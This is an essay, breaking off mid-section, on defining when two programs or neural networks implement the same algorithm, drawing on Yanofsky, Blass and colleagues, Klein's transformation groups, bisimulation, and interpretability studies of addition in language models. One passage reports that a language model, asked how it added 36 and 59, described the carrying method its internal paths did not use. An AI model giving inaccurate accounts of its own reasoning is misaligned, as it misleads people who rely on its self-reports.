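# When two programs or neural networks count as the same algorithm

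## Programs, algorithms and the functions they compute

An algorithm is a method for computing something in definite steps, such as the long addition that children learn at school. A program is a complete statement of a method in a form that a machine can execute. If Alice writes a sorting method in Python and Bob writes the same method in C, most computer scientists would say that the two programs implement the same algorithm. Computer scientists can define a program exactly, because it is a text in a language with fixed rules. Since the 1930s they have also had an exact account of which functions programs can compute. But they have no agreed definition of the algorithm that Alice's and Bob's programs share.

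Logicians have worked for decades on the question of when two programs count as the same algorithm. The question now also matters to people who study trained neural networks, because they often report that a network "implements" some algorithm. One approach is to list the ways of rewriting a program that don't change its method, and to count two programs as the same algorithm when these rewritings can turn one into the other. This gives a definition, but someone still has to decide which rewritings belong on the list.

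### Three levels and one small sum

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, distinguishes three levels, with programs at the top, algorithms in the middle and functions at the bottom. A function is only the pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of the method used to compute them. Every program expresses one algorithm and every algorithm computes one function, but many programs can express the same algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

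A small task makes the levels concrete: add the whole numbers from 1 to n. Program A starts from zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. Program B starts from zero and adds n first, then n − 1, and so on down to 1. Program C computes n(n + 1)/2. For n = 5 the three programs pass through these values:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 15 |
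| 4 | 10 | 14 | |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | |

All three return 15, and they agree for every other n too. To see that C always matches A, suppose the formula is right for some n. The next total is n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for n + 1. So the three programs compute the same function.

C plainly uses another method. It takes three operations whether n is 5 or 5 million, while A and B take n additions.

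A and B are harder to judge. Someone who thinks of the method as "add up all the numbers" will regard the order as a detail, since whole numbers have the same total in any order. But the two programs share no value before the last step. After three steps, A holds 6, the correct answer for n = 3, while B holds 12, which is not the answer for any n. A programmer who wants the running totals can therefore use A but not B. If the numbers were decimals and the machine rounded after each addition, the two orders could return slightly different totals.

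The difficulty also arises outside toy examples. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which has one version that uses division and another that uses repeated subtraction. For 15 and 6, division leaves the remainder 3, and 3 divides 6 exactly, so the answer is 3. Subtraction takes (15, 6) to (9, 6), then (3, 6), then (3, 3), which gives the same answer. The subtraction version is slower, but a child who has not learned to divide can carry it out. "The Euclidean algorithm" now usually means the division version, although Euclid described the subtraction version. Most mathematicians would probably call both versions by that name, as Blass and colleagues observe, but it is just as easy to argue that they are two algorithms.

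### Too strict and too loose

The simplest test of sameness is to compare the programs' texts, but this counts far too many programs as different algorithms. Renaming the variable that holds the total in program A changes the text but not the method. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017), a mini-course by Yanofsky, lists other such differences. One program may repeat a process n times in a loop, while another repeats it n − 1 times in the loop and then performs it once more outside. Two programs may also carry out a pair of unrelated processes in opposite orders. The mini-course also gives the example of a teacher who explains an algorithm to thirty students and sends them home to program it. If the students don't copy, they return with thirty different programs. Comparing texts would count these as thirty algorithms, but teachers and everyone else would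 ordinarily say that the students had all programmed the same one.

Comparing functions has the opposite problem, because it counts different algorithms as the same. Mergesort and quicksort, for example, both compute the function "sort". Mergesort cuts a list into halves, sorts each half and merges the results. It splits [3, 1, 4, 2] into [3, 1] and [4, 2], sorts these into [1, 3] and [2, 4], and merges them into [1, 2, 3, 4]. Quicksort picks one element, moves the smaller elements in front of it and the larger ones behind it, and then sorts each side the same way. Computer scientists say that mergesort takes time proportional to n log n on a list of n elements, while quicksort can need about n² steps on some lists. These statements must describe something between the function and the program, because the two methods share a function and the statements aren't about one person's program.

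Any relation of "same algorithm" should therefore hold between a program and itself, and never between programs that compute different functions. Having the same text is the strictest such relation, computing the same function is the loosest, and many others lie between them.

Two programs are functionally equivalent if, for every input, both return the same output or neither returns anything. Even for this loose standard of sameness, no procedure can decide all pairs of programs, as the entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains. To find out whether a program P stops on input x, we could write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then returns 0, and compare it with a program that returns 0 at once. If P stops on x, the two are functionally equivalent. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything, so they are not. A general test for functional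 equivalence would therefore tell us whether any given program stops on any given input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it.

Any two programs are still either functionally equivalent or not, and in particular cases, such as A and C, a few lines of algebra show which. But no single procedure works for every pair. A stricter relation is sometimes easier to test than a looser one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes program outlines, called schemes, that the Soviet mathematician Yu. I. Yanov introduced in the 1950s. Two schemes count as equivalent only if they allow exactly the same sequences of operations from beginning to end. There is a procedure that tests this for any pair of schemes, and mathematicians have found a complete set of transformations that turn any scheme into any equivalent one.

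### Shore's problem

At a June 2000 panel on the future of mathematical logic, the logician Richard Shore ended with three problems that he called "probably pie-in-the-sky". The last, which appears in Buss, Kechris and colleagues' *The Prospects for Mathematical Logic in the Twenty-First Century*, is to find a formal definition of algorithm and give a conclusive argument for it. Shore wanted the definition to allow that two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm, and that other programs for the same function express different ones.

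Shore also asked for "the appropriate analog of the Church-Turing thesis". That thesis is about functions, the bottom level. It holds that any function a person can compute by following fixed rules can also be computed by a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Nobody can prove the thesis in the ordinary sense, because one side of it is an informal idea, but Turing and others argued for it so well that mathematicians now treat "computable" as an exact term. Shore wanted an equally convincing definition of algorithms, one level up, "up to some precise equivalence relation".

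An equivalence relation is reflexive (everything bears it to itself), symmetric (if P bears it to Q, then Q bears it to P) and transitive (if P bears it to Q and Q bears it to R, then P bears it to R). Having the same birthday is an equivalence relation. Having running times within one second of each other is not, because it isn't transitive. If three programs take 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 seconds, the first two are within a second of each other and so are the last two, but the first and third differ by 1.6 seconds.

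The equivalence class of P is the set of everything equivalent to P. An equivalence relation puts each object in exactly one class. If R belonged to the classes of both P and Q, then P would be equivalent to R and R to Q, so P would be equivalent to Q and their classes would be the same. Mathematicians define a fraction as an equivalence class of pairs of whole numbers. The pairs (3, 5) and (6, 10) are different, but they belong to the same class because 3 × 10 = 5 × 6. Yanofsky proposes to define an algorithm similarly, as a class of programs, but Blass and colleagues argue that no equivalence relation on programs can match the intuitive notion.

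We need the idea of an invertible map to compare programs, and later networks, whose internal values look different. A map sends each item in one set to an item in another, and it is invertible if there is a second map such that each undoes the other. On the integers, the map that sends s to 15 − s is invertible because applying it twice gives back s. Squaring is not invertible because 3 and −3 both go to 9, so the original number can't be recovered from the result. An invertible map can change every value without losing any information.

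### A neural network as a program

An artificial neural network is also a program. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple rule to the total. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. A common rule is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write out a small network in which the first two units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with weights of 1 and −1. Inputs of 5 and 3 give activations of 2 and 0, while inputs of 4 and 4 give 0 and 0. Both activations are 0 exactly when the inputs are equal. In a trained network,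 the weights are set by an automatic procedure that adjusts them step by step to fit a collection of examples. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network is then as definite an object as program A. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) treats networks as programs in a language whose basic operations are layers.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight and activation in such a program, and attribute the difficulty of understanding it to the complexity of the whole. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so anyone can run two networks on a finite list of inputs and check whether they agree. The algorithm, the middle level, is harder to identify. If a single unit has five weights of 1 and receives the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, its total is 15. The definition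 of the unit doesn't specify an order of addition, which leaves unclear whether the unit is running A or B.

### Why claims about networks need a criterion

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's weights and activations to try to work out how it gets its results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as learning "parameters that implement neural algorithms", and *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the field's favorite comparison, which is to an engineer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a compiled program has an original source text to recover, while nobody chose a method for the network and wrote it down.

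A system's correct answer does not show which method it used, and neither does its own explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model (a network trained to predict text), adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the sum roughly while a parallel path works out the last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, its reply describes the school method of carrying the 1.

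Two studies of addition in largely the same language models reached different conclusions about whether the models use an algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama3. They found that about 200 units in each of the middle and late layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct arithmetic. Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One, for example, became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. The team classified 91% of the most important units by the pattern they responded to, and concluded that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics".

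Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number lie close to a kind of helix, in which one part grows steadily with the number and the others go round in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They concluded that the models add with the "Clock" algorithm, which amounts to turning a dial by the first number, then by the second, and reading off the result. They then gave the model a different sum and replaced its activations for the first number with values from the fitted helix. This raised the score of the answer to the original sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the network's own activations. This is good evidence that the helix matters for addition, but weaker evidence that the models use the Clock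 algorithm, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one.

The two conclusions contradict each other as worded, but the measurements may not. A unit that becomes active when both numbers are odd is a heuristic in one study's terms, while in the other's it reads the circle that repeats every 2. Whether many such units, added together, carry out the Clock or an alternative to it depends on what counts as the same algorithm, and neither study had an agreed standard for that. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the whole field has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation".

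The problem remains in more recent work. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats carrying as essential to addition and therefore doubts that the circuits found so far capture what the models do. That doubt is justified only if every method of adding must carry, but a table of stored sums can add without carrying. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies a related task and concedes that its methods do not single out one algorithm, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

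The answer has practical consequences because people use claims about algorithms to predict what a network will do on untried inputs. A table that stores 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 agrees with program A for every n up to 5 but has nothing to return for n = 6. Someone who learns that a network "runs A" will expect it to return 21 for n = 6. The reliability of that expectation depends on the standard used to count the network and A as the same algorithm.

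## How a class of transformations defines sameness

The idea that an algorithm is a class of programs seems to have started with the computer scientist Robin Milner. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) therefore gives the name "Milner's algorithmic equivalence hypothesis" to the claim that some equivalence relation on programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

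The argument for defining sameness by a set of allowed changes starts with the fact that some changes to a program clearly keep its algorithm. Having the same algorithm is an equivalence relation, and any set of changes that meets a few simple conditions sorts all programs into non-overlapping classes. Choosing the set of changes therefore determines when two programs count as the same algorithm.

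### From changes to classes

Renaming variables is the usual example of a change that keeps the algorithm the same. *EquiBench* (2025), a collection of program pairs for testing whether language models recognize functional equivalence, describes renaming as a "pure syntactic transformation", but treats the difference between a recursive Fibonacci program and a loop-based one as algorithmic.

Regrouping a program's steps also leaves the algorithm unchanged. Suppose a program runs procedures f, g and h in order. One programmer puts f and g into a subroutine and then calls h, while another calls f and then a subroutine containing g and h. The texts differ, but the machine runs the same procedures in the same order on the same values.

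Even renaming a variable can break a program. Program A, which adds the numbers from 1 to n in ascending order, might keep its running total in a variable t and count with a variable i. Renaming t to i would give both variables the same name, and the program would no longer compute the sum. Swapping the two names everywhere is safe, and swapping them again restores the original text.

A transformation, for this purpose, is a map that sends each program to a program for the same function. (Without that condition, a class could contain both a sorting program and an adding program.) A set of transformations is a group if it contains the identity, which changes nothing, an inverse for each of its members, and the combined effect of any two of them. Count P and Q as equivalent when some transformation in the group turns P into Q. Yanofsky (2018), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, derives each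 property of an equivalence relation from one property of the group:

- The identity turns P into P, so the relation is reflexive.
- If a transformation turns P into Q, its inverse turns Q into P, so the relation is symmetric.
- If one transformation turns P into Q and another turns Q into R, their combination turns P into R, so the relation is transitive.

The orbit of a program P is the set of programs that the group's transformations can turn P into. Two programs count as the same when one is in the other's orbit. The orbits are the equivalence classes of this relation, so every program lies in exactly one of them.

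Suppose six programs, numbered 1 to 6, compute the same function, and two swaps are allowed. The swap (1 2) exchanges programs 1 and 2 and leaves the rest alone, and (3 4) does the same for programs 3 and 4. With the identity and the transformation that makes both swaps, they form a group of four, because each of the four undoes itself and combining any two gives one of the four. The orbits are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}, so by this standard the six programs express four algorithms. Allowing the swap (2 3) as well connects 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, which leaves three algorithms: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} and {6}.

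### Doubts about symmetry and transitivity

The step from transformations to classes is a theorem, so any objection to the argument must concern another premise. In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) denies that algorithms are equivalence classes, using the two versions of Euclid's method as a counterexample. The subtraction version has a loop where the remainder version has a single instruction to find a remainder. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. But a program can implement the remainder version without implementing the subtraction version. For example, it could find the remainder of 1,000 divided by 7 by long division instead of by 142 subtractions. The two algorithms therefore share some programs but not all. Seiller concludes that implementation gives a preorder,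 a relation that is reflexive and transitive but need not be symmetric.

Seiller's relation is asymmetric because the remainder version leaves open a step that the subtraction version fills in. This does not show that "P uses the same method as Q" can be true while "Q uses the same method as P" is false. The example is a problem for the view that every program expresses exactly one algorithm, since a program that subtracts repeatedly implements both versions. A defender of equivalence classes can answer that the level of detail has to be settled first. If the allowed changes include replacing one way of finding a remainder with another, all the programs for the remainder version can fall into one class. If they don't, that class splits, and the subtraction programs form one of the pieces. Seiller's inclusion is then the inclusion of a class under the stricter standard in a class under the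 looser one. The defender can speak of *the* algorithm that a program expresses only after a standard has been chosen.

Because sameness is transitive, a long chain of harmless changes might make programs with quite different methods count as the same algorithm, and perhaps all the programs for a function. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) describes a chain that seems to do this. It uses an imaginary programming language in which every program has two blocks of code and a switch that sets which block runs. A programmer starts with quicksort in the first block and nothing in the second, then writes mergesort into the unused block one character at a time, which never affects what the program does. Flipping the switch then completes the
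change from quicksort to mergesort, though every step looks trivial.

The last step is flawed because a transformation has to preserve the function of every program to which it applies, and flipping the switch does so only if both blocks compute the same function. No procedure can check that in general. A transformation that flips the switch safely must have information about particular equivalent programs built into it, so it is not a trivial change.

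Doubrovinski also proves that no finite list of computable, function-preserving transformations connects all the programs for a given function. If such a list existed, a procedure could start from one program for the function, apply the transformations in every possible order, and so output all the programs for that function and no others. Computability theory shows that no procedure can do this. The result still holds if transformations can be applied in reverse, because the procedure could also search for the programs that a transformation turns into a given one. Any finite list of such transformations therefore gives a stricter standard than functional equivalence. That standard may still not be the one people want, since a badly chosen list could join one particular mergesort program to one particular quicksort program.

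Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two programs are the same algorithm with a distance between them. The size of a transformation is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, so renaming is small, while a transformation that turns one complicated program into an unrelated one is large. Two programs can be connected by many chains of transformations, and the distance between them is the size of the largest step in the chain whose largest step is smallest. If P is within distance t of Q, and Q is within t of R, joining their chains gives a chain from P to R with no step larger than t. Being within distance t is therefore transitive, unlike having running times within one second of each other. Each value of t, which someone has to choose, sorts programs into clusters, and raising t merges them into bigger ones. Doubrovinski proves symmetry only up to a fixed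 constant, so the clusters' boundaries are slightly imprecise, and for most functions no procedure can even approximate the distances.

### Changes without an inverse

Deleting dead code, meaning instructions whose results a program never uses, also seems to leave the algorithm unchanged. But deletion has no inverse. Suppose programs P and Q are identical to program R, except that P also contains the useless line "y = 7" and Q contains the useless line "z = 9". Deletion turns both P and Q into R, and R alone doesn't show which line to restore. So a set of transformations that includes deletion is not a group, and the relation "some allowed change turns the first program into the second" is not symmetric.

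The remedy is to count P and Q as equivalent if a finite series of steps leads from one to the other, where each step applies or undoes an allowed change. For example, deleting "y = 7" turns P into R, and undoing the deletion of "z = 9" turns R into Q. Mathematicians call this the equivalence relation generated by the changes. It is the strictest equivalence relation under which every allowed change leaves the algorithm the same. When the changes form a group, the equivalence classes are again the orbits, because undoing a change is then itself an allowed change. Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with their weights, is a change of this kind.

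The relation generated by a class of transformations is symmetric, so each transformation also counts in reverse. If deleting useless code preserves the algorithm, so does adding it, and a program that first counts to a billion for no reason expresses the same algorithm as one that does not. Someone who regards running time as part of the algorithm should allow deleting only code that never runs.

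### Does choosing the changes presuppose the answer?

A more basic objection is that the definition is circular. It relies on the set of changes that preserve the algorithm, but to identify those changes, we would already need to know when two programs have the same algorithm.

Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, develops this objection against Milner's proposal that two machines carry out the same algorithm if each can simulate the other, with their steps matching up. Dean considers two machines that run Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins all the points of a network. One machine stores the network as a table and the other as a list, so they take different numbers of elementary steps to add a link. If single steps have to match, the machines run different algorithms, which seems wrong. If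 only the beginning and end have to match, all programs for the same function run the same algorithm, which is wrong too. A standard between these extremes has to specify which stretches of each machine's work count as "add a link". Dean argues that one can do this only after deciding that both machines run Kruskal's algorithm, which is what the definition was supposed to determine.

Dean also criticizes lists of permitted changes to program texts, such as renaming variables, saying they often have "an ad hoc flavor". Yanofsky models the definition of an algorithm on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's definition of number. Frege explained "the number of cups equals the number of saucers" by saying that one can pair the cups with the saucers and have none left over, which a waiter can do without being able to count. But Dean finds no relation between programs that is as independent of the notion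 of an algorithm as pairing is of the notion of a number.

Geometry offers a way to answer the charge of circularity. By the later nineteenth century, mathematicians were working with several geometries, which differed in the features of a figure that mattered. Klein's *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* (1872) unified them by defining each geometry by a space and a group of transformations of that space. Each geometry studies the properties that its transformations leave unchanged. *Invariances in Physics and Group Theory* (2013) quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl's summary of this scheme, in which figures that the group can carry into one another "are to be considered as the same". The orbit criterion applies the same rule to programs.

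Ordinary geometry allows shifts, turns, reflections and enlargements. Klein calls these the principal group. Under this group, a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 is the same figure as one with sides 6, 8 and 10, so angles and ratios of lengths are geometric properties but absolute length is not. Without the enlargements, the two triangles are different figures. Projective geometry also allows the changes that occur when a lamp casts a shadow on a tilted surface. A circular hoop can have an elliptical shadow, so circles and ellipses become the same figure and even ratios of lengths no longer count. In general, a larger group leaves fewer properties unchanged. (Klein's original definition of a group left out inverses, and a footnote in the English translation adds them. They matter because the shifts to the right, for example, are closed under combination but cannot bring a figure back.)

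One can use this scheme without knowing in advance which figures are "really" the same, because the group is described by what it does to points, and the group determines which figures are the same. Similarly, one can describe "exchange two variable names" or "regroup three procedures" by its effect on a program's text, without mentioning algorithms. Opinions about algorithms may guide the choice of changes, but they are not part of the definition. The choice then determines which properties belong to the algorithm. If the list allows a programmer to reverse the order of a sum, program A is the same algorithm as program B, which adds the same numbers in descending order, and the running totals belong to the programs rather than to their shared algorithm. Someone who needs the running totals to be part of the algorithm can follow a rule of Klein's and keep only the transformations that leave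 the feature of interest unchanged.

This reply removes the circularity but weakens the claim. It defines "the same algorithm relative to these changes", while Dean's target is the view that algorithms are mathematical objects we already refer to in ordinary talk. The comparison with geometry is also imperfect. Klein describes the choice of group as "quite arbitrary" in general, but adds that in ordinary space one group, the principal group, stands out by its meaning. Programs have no agreed counterpart to it. A more modest aim is to narrow the choice. Middelburg (2024), in *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm*, defines three equivalence relations on abstract objects called proto-algorithms. Two of these relations serve as bounds for an appropriate one.

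### Programs as trees

The most detailed attempt to write out such a list of changes is Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*. It uses a very small programming language, the language of primitive recursive functions, whose programs always finish. The language has three kinds of basic function on the whole numbers: one returns 0 whatever its input, one adds 1, and the projections pick out one of several inputs. There are three ways to build larger programs:

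- Composition, written g ∘ f, runs f and then runs g on the result.
- Bracket, written ⟨f, g⟩, runs f and g on the same input and returns both results.
- Recursion, written f ♯ g, is a loop. It starts with the value f(x) and then applies g a given number of times, each time to x and the latest value.

Every program in this language is a tree. Its leaves are basic functions, and each branching point is labeled C, B or R for the operation that joins the two branches below it. The program for x + y, for example, has R at the top. Its left branch returns x, and its right branch adds 1 to the latest value. To compute 3 + 2, the program starts from 3 and applies the right branch twice, giving 4 and then 5. The language can't express every computable function, so Yanofsky's definition covers only some algorithms.

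Yanofsky then lists fifteen relations that equate trees. If two trees differ only in a subtree, and a relation equates the two subtrees, then the whole trees are equivalent as well. These are some of the simpler relations, with "id" for a projection that passes its input on unchanged and "first" for one that keeps the first of two results:

| Relation | What it equates |
|---|---|
| h ∘ (g ∘ f) ≈ (h ∘ g) ∘ f | Two ways of grouping three procedures |
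| f ∘ id ≈ f | A procedure with and without an idle step before it |
| ⟨f₁, f₂⟩ ∘ g ≈ ⟨f₁ ∘ g, f₂ ∘ g⟩ | Running g once for both f₁ and f₂, and running it once for each |
| first ∘ ⟨f, g⟩ ≈ f | Computing a result that the program then throws away, and not computing it |

Other relations concern loops. One equates a single loop that carries out two unrelated processes with two loops that carry out one process each. Another lets a programmer move the boundary of a loop. For example, two programs can produce the sequence f, g₁, g₂, g₁, g₂, g₁. One runs f, goes twice round a loop that does g₁ and then g₂, and finishes with g₁. The other runs f and g₁, and then goes twice round a loop that does g₂ and then g₁. Both perform the same steps in the same order, so Yanofsky equates them.

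Four of the fifteen relations discard part of a tree, as when a program throws away the result of g, and these four are the only one-way changes in the list. Yanofsky calls the wasteful trees "stupid descriptions". He uses the equivalence classes that all fifteen relations generate.

Because of the third relation in the table, the number of additions a program performs is not a property of its algorithm in this scheme. A program can double a number by adding it to itself, which is add ∘ ⟨id, id⟩. Doubling ten times in a row takes ten additions. But the relation allows a programmer to compute the input to each doubling twice, once for each of the two numbers that the program adds. Doing this at every level gives an equivalent tree that performs 1 addition for one doubling, 3 for two, 7 for three, and 1,023 for ten.

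Yanofsky finds that the eleven relations that discard nothing all preserve a program's loop depth, which is the greatest number of loops nested inside one another. The other four can lower it, because the part they discard may contain the most deeply nested loops. Yanofsky therefore defines an algorithm's loop depth as the smallest depth among its programs.

Before the relations are applied, h ∘ (g ∘ f) and (h ∘ g) ∘ f are different trees, so composition depends on the grouping. Once the relations merge equivalent trees, the resulting classes form a category. A category consists of arrows that one can join end to end, where grouping makes no difference and every endpoint has an arrow that does nothing. Here the arrows are algorithms, and the endpoints record how many numbers go in and come out. The category also has counterparts of bracket and recursion. Yanofsky proves that it is initial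 among categories with these operations, which means that there is exactly one way to map it into any other such category while preserving the operations. Roughly speaking, it contains only the algorithms that the operations can build, and it equates programs only when the laws for those operations require them to be equal.

This theorem justifies the list by more than intuition about cases, because it shows that the relations are the standard algebraic laws for composition, pairing and loops. The list is still a choice, since one could ask for a structure with more or fewer laws. Yanofsky presents the relations as ones most people can accept, and calls whether two programs are essentially the same "a subjective decision".

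The construction is also better at showing that two programs are the same than at showing that they differ. One chain of relations is enough to prove sameness, but proving difference requires ruling out every possible chain. The usual way is to find an invariant, a property that no allowed change alters, and show that the two programs differ in it. Yanofsky writes out mergesort and insertion sort in the language and calls them clearly different algorithms. Few people would doubt this, since insertion sort puts items one by one into their correct places in a growing list, but the paper gives no proof and leaves a general method for proving such differences as an open problem.

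### Every choice at once

Blass and colleagues criticized this list as subjective. In reply, Yanofsky's *Galois Theory of Algorithms* studies all the possible lists together. The title refers to Évariste Galois's theory, which relates the number systems between a smaller one and a larger one to groups of symmetries of the larger. In Yanofsky's version, programs are at one end and functions at the other. Each notion of algorithm lies between them as a quotient of the set of programs, in which each class of equivalent programs is treated as a single object.

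The symmetries are the permutations of programs that send each program to one for the same function. Every group of such permutations yields a notion of algorithm, namely its orbits. In the other direction, every notion of algorithm yields a group: take all the permutations that keep each program inside its class. For the six programs of the earlier example, some of the possibilities are:

| Permutations allowed | How many | Classes |
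|---|---|---|
| Only the identity | 1 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} |
| The identity, and both swaps at once | 2 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6} |
| The identity, (1 2), (3 4), and both swaps at once | 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6} |
| The six rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} |
| All permutations | 720 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} |

If the group of transformations contains only the identity, every program is a different algorithm. If it contains all permutations, two programs are the same algorithm exactly when they are functionally equivalent. Enlarging the group can merge classes but never split them.

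Different groups can give the same classes, as the group of two and the group of four do, so two people can allow different transformations and still agree about every pair of programs. Such agreement is common, since six objects have 1,455 groups of permutations but only 203 partitions into classes. Yanofsky proves that going from a partition to its group and back always returns the original partition. Going from a group to its partition and back may return a larger group. For example, the group of two comes back as the group of four, because making either swap alone also keeps every object in its class, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Yanofsky calls a group "restricted" if it comes back unchanged, and shows that restricted groups correspond one to one with notions of algorithm.

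The same theorem shows that groups can also describe the sameness defined by one-way changes such as deletion. Deletion and its reversals sort items into classes, and the permutations that keep every item in its class form a group whose orbits are exactly those classes.

These permutations can be rather artificial. Programmers expect that replacing part of a program with an equivalent part gives an equivalent program. But the swap (1 2) exchanges two programs and leaves longer programs containing program 1 unchanged. To respect composition, it would also have to exchange "program 1, then program 5" with "program 2, then program 5". Yanofsky points out that only the identity respects composition, bracket and recursion while leaving the basic functions unchanged. Every program is built from the basic functions by those three operations, so such a permutation must leave every program unchanged.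 The relations on trees do allow programmers to replace parts, but no group of permutations that respect all three operations can produce them. They have to be defined as the equivalence relations that rewriting rules generate.

The choice of rules also affects whether a procedure can test for sameness. If regrouping is the only allowed change, a procedure can move all the groupings in both programs to the left and compare the results. It can handle idle steps by deleting them, and Yanofsky describes a similar standard form for the laws of bracket. But he infers from earlier work by Mitsuhiro Okada and Philip Scott that once the rules include the laws for loops, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they express the same algorithm.

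## Whether one equivalence relation can fit every purpose

Yanofsky's relations apply to the text of a program. Computer scientists have also defined several relations that compare programs by what happens when they run. Which programs count as equivalent depends on the relation chosen, even for programs A, B and C, which add the numbers from 1 to n in ascending order, in descending order and by the formula n(n + 1)/2, respectively.

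### Matching programs step by step

The state of a running program is everything that determines what it will do next. For program A, the state consists of n, the next number to add and the total so far. Each step takes the program from one state to another. In 1971 Milner proposed comparing programs by pairing their states. Program Q simulates program P if there is a pairing that meets two conditions:

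- Every starting state of P has a partner among the starting states of Q.
- Whenever P can step from a state s to a state s′, Q can step from any partner of s to a partner of s′.

Partners must usually also match in some specified way, such as displaying the same output. Otherwise, the pairing shows little more than that Q can keep running for as long as P does.

Two programs that make choices can simulate each other and still behave differently. Suppose P loads a page and can then print it. Q also loads the page, but may then be either able to print or stuck. Q simulates P, because Q can load the page and reach the state where it can print. P simulates Q, because P can do everything that Q can do. A bisimulation is a single pairing of states that works as a simulation in both directions, and P and Q have none. Q's stuck state could only be paired with P's state after loading, but P can print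 from there and Q can't. Middelburg requires a bisimulation for programs that make choices. A, B and C make no choices, and such programs are bisimilar whenever they simulate each other.

Whether A and B are bisimilar depends on what paired states must have in common. Suppose we pair the state of A after each number of additions with the state of B after the same number. If only the final output must match, this pairing is a bisimulation, because both programs stop after n additions with the same result. If paired states must hold the same running total, no pairing works. For n = 5, A holds 1 after its first step and B holds 5. C always finishes after three operations, so for most values of n it isn't bisimilar to A or B even when only the final output must match. It is bisimilar to them under that condition for n = 3, where A goes through 1, 3 and 6 while C goes through 4, 12 and 6.

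The logician Yuri Gurevich defined a much stricter relation for what he calls abstract state machines. Each state is a collection of objects with named functions and relations on them, and the program lists the values to change at each step and the conditions for changing them. The programmer chooses the level of detail, so finding a remainder can be one step or many. Two machines are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for getting from each state to the next.

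Behavioural equivalence distinguishes some programs that almost everyone would call the same. Even renaming a variable produces a program that is not equivalent to the original, because it changes the states. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007), which extends the theory to programs that exchange information with their surroundings, also requires equivalent programs to behave alike in every state, including states that no run can reach. Suppose a programmer adds to A the instruction "if the total is negative, set it to 0". The total is never negative in a run of A, so the instruction changes no run, but the new program is not equivalent to the old one.

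Behavioural equivalence ignores everything that happens within a step. Blass and colleagues describe a program that sets its output by following a tree of yes-or-no questions, six levels deep. The tree contains 63 questions, but the program needs only six on any run. A second program has a separate rule for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations of answers, so it seems to need all 63. Both finish in one step with the same result, so they are equivalent. Blass and colleagues accept this, and say that anyone who cares about the extra work should write the programs so that the states record it, for instance with a variable that marks each question as used.

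In cognitive science, Zenon Pylyshyn used the term "strong equivalence" for cases where a computer model and a person not only give the same answers but also carry out the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. He proposed using response times as evidence, since a model that goes through the same steps as a person should take longer on the same problems. If people adding the numbers from 1 to n in their heads take steadily longer as n grows, they are probably not using C. But their times would not distinguish A from B, so a psychologist would have to interrupt them and ask for a subtotal.

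### Whether running time is part of the algorithm

Pylyshyn treated time as evidence about which algorithm someone uses. One could go further and make running time part of the standard, so that programs with different running times never count as the same algorithm. Gurevich and Huggins (1997), in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, list four standards of equivalence, two of which do this. If every addition takes equally long, their four standards give these verdicts on the summation programs:

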